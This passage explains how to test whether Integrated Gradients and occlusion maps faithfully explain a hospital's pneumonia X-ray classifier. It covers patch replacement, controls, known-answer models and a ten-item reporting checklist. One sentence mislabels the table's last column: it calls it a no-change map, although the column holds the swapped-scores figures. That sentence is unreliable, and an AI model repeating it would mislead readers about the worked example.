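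They should first write down the question: how much would the pneumonia score fall if this part of the X-ray looked as it does in a healthy patient? The score should be the network's output before it becomes a probability, because probabilities level off near 1. The features can be the 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

The staff choose the intervention to fit their question. They replace a patch with the same patch from an aligned X-ray of a healthy patient, blend the edges and average over 20 such donors. Integrated Gradients should use the same 20 X-rays as baselines, so that the method and the test make the same comparison. To check that blending itself doesn't distort the score, the staff swap patches between healthy patients, which should barely change it. They should also repeat the test with a fill that the attribution method does not use, such as blurring, because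 sharing a baseline with the test gives a method an advantage.

Replacing one patch at a time is too easy for occlusion, so the plan includes pairs and larger groups. For each replacement, the staff add up the attribution scores of the replaced patches and compare the total with the measured fall. These are invented figures for one X-ray:

| Patches replaced | Measured fall | Predicted by the attribution | Predicted after swapping the scores of the token and patch B |
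|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Lung patch A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lung patch B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Token and patch A | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.015 | 1.155 |

The last column is one of the controls, a map that predicts no change anywhere, which would have an error of 2.45. Other useful controls are the same scores shuffled among all 196 patches and a different patient's map. Before seeing any results, the staff should choose the largest error they can accept. They might accept an error of 0.3, for example, if changes that small would never alter a diagnosis. They should calculate the uncertainty by resampling patients rather than patches, because patches from one X-ray are not independent.

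If the real map does no better than the shuffled ones, the attribution may be poor or the test may be too weak to detect a good one. The staff can distinguish these possibilities by using a model with a known answer. They can retrain a copy of the network with one corner of the picture disconnected from the output, so that any attribution to that corner is an error. They can also train several copies on data in which the token appears in a growing share of the pneumonia cases, and measure how much each copy relies on the token by pasting it into healthy X-rays. The attribution to the token should rise with that reliance. Because the copies have the same design as the hospital's network, testing them will reveal faults that come from the design, but not those peculiar to one set of learned weights.

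Integrated Gradients and occlusion may still give different maps. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explain the same output and features, that they use the same baseline and the same meaning of absence, and that neither has a large approximation error. Only then should anyone report a real disagreement. They also propose a checklist of ten things to report, which the hospital could fill in like this for Integrated Gradients:

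| Item | Entry for the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Network design and training data; pneumonia score before conversion to a probability; individual X-rays |
| 2. Features and display | 196 patches; signed scores summed over pixels, with no clipping or smoothing |
| 3. Baseline | 20 aligned X-rays of healthy patients |
| 4. Meaning of absence | The same region of a healthy patient's X-ray |
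| 5. Path or sampling | Straight line from each baseline, 200 steps |
| 6. Axioms | Completeness, both parts of sensitivity, implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output; random seeds; variation between donors |
| 8. Randomisation check | Similarity of the maps before and after randomising the weights |
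| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Prediction error for single patches, pairs and groups; change in the map when the X-ray changes slightly |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Visible seams, imperfect alignment, unusual images halfway along the path |

Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, and one of their own examples shows that it needs additions. For an illustrative credit model, they report an infidelity of 0.012 but not the figure for random scores, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.012 is good. The example also omits the stability measure that item 9 requires. The hospital should therefore add the results for its controls, the tolerance it set in advance and the results from the networks with known answers. It should also report every score it calculated, including the unfavourable ones, because a team that reports only one measure could probably find one among the 41 groups on which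 its preferred method wins.
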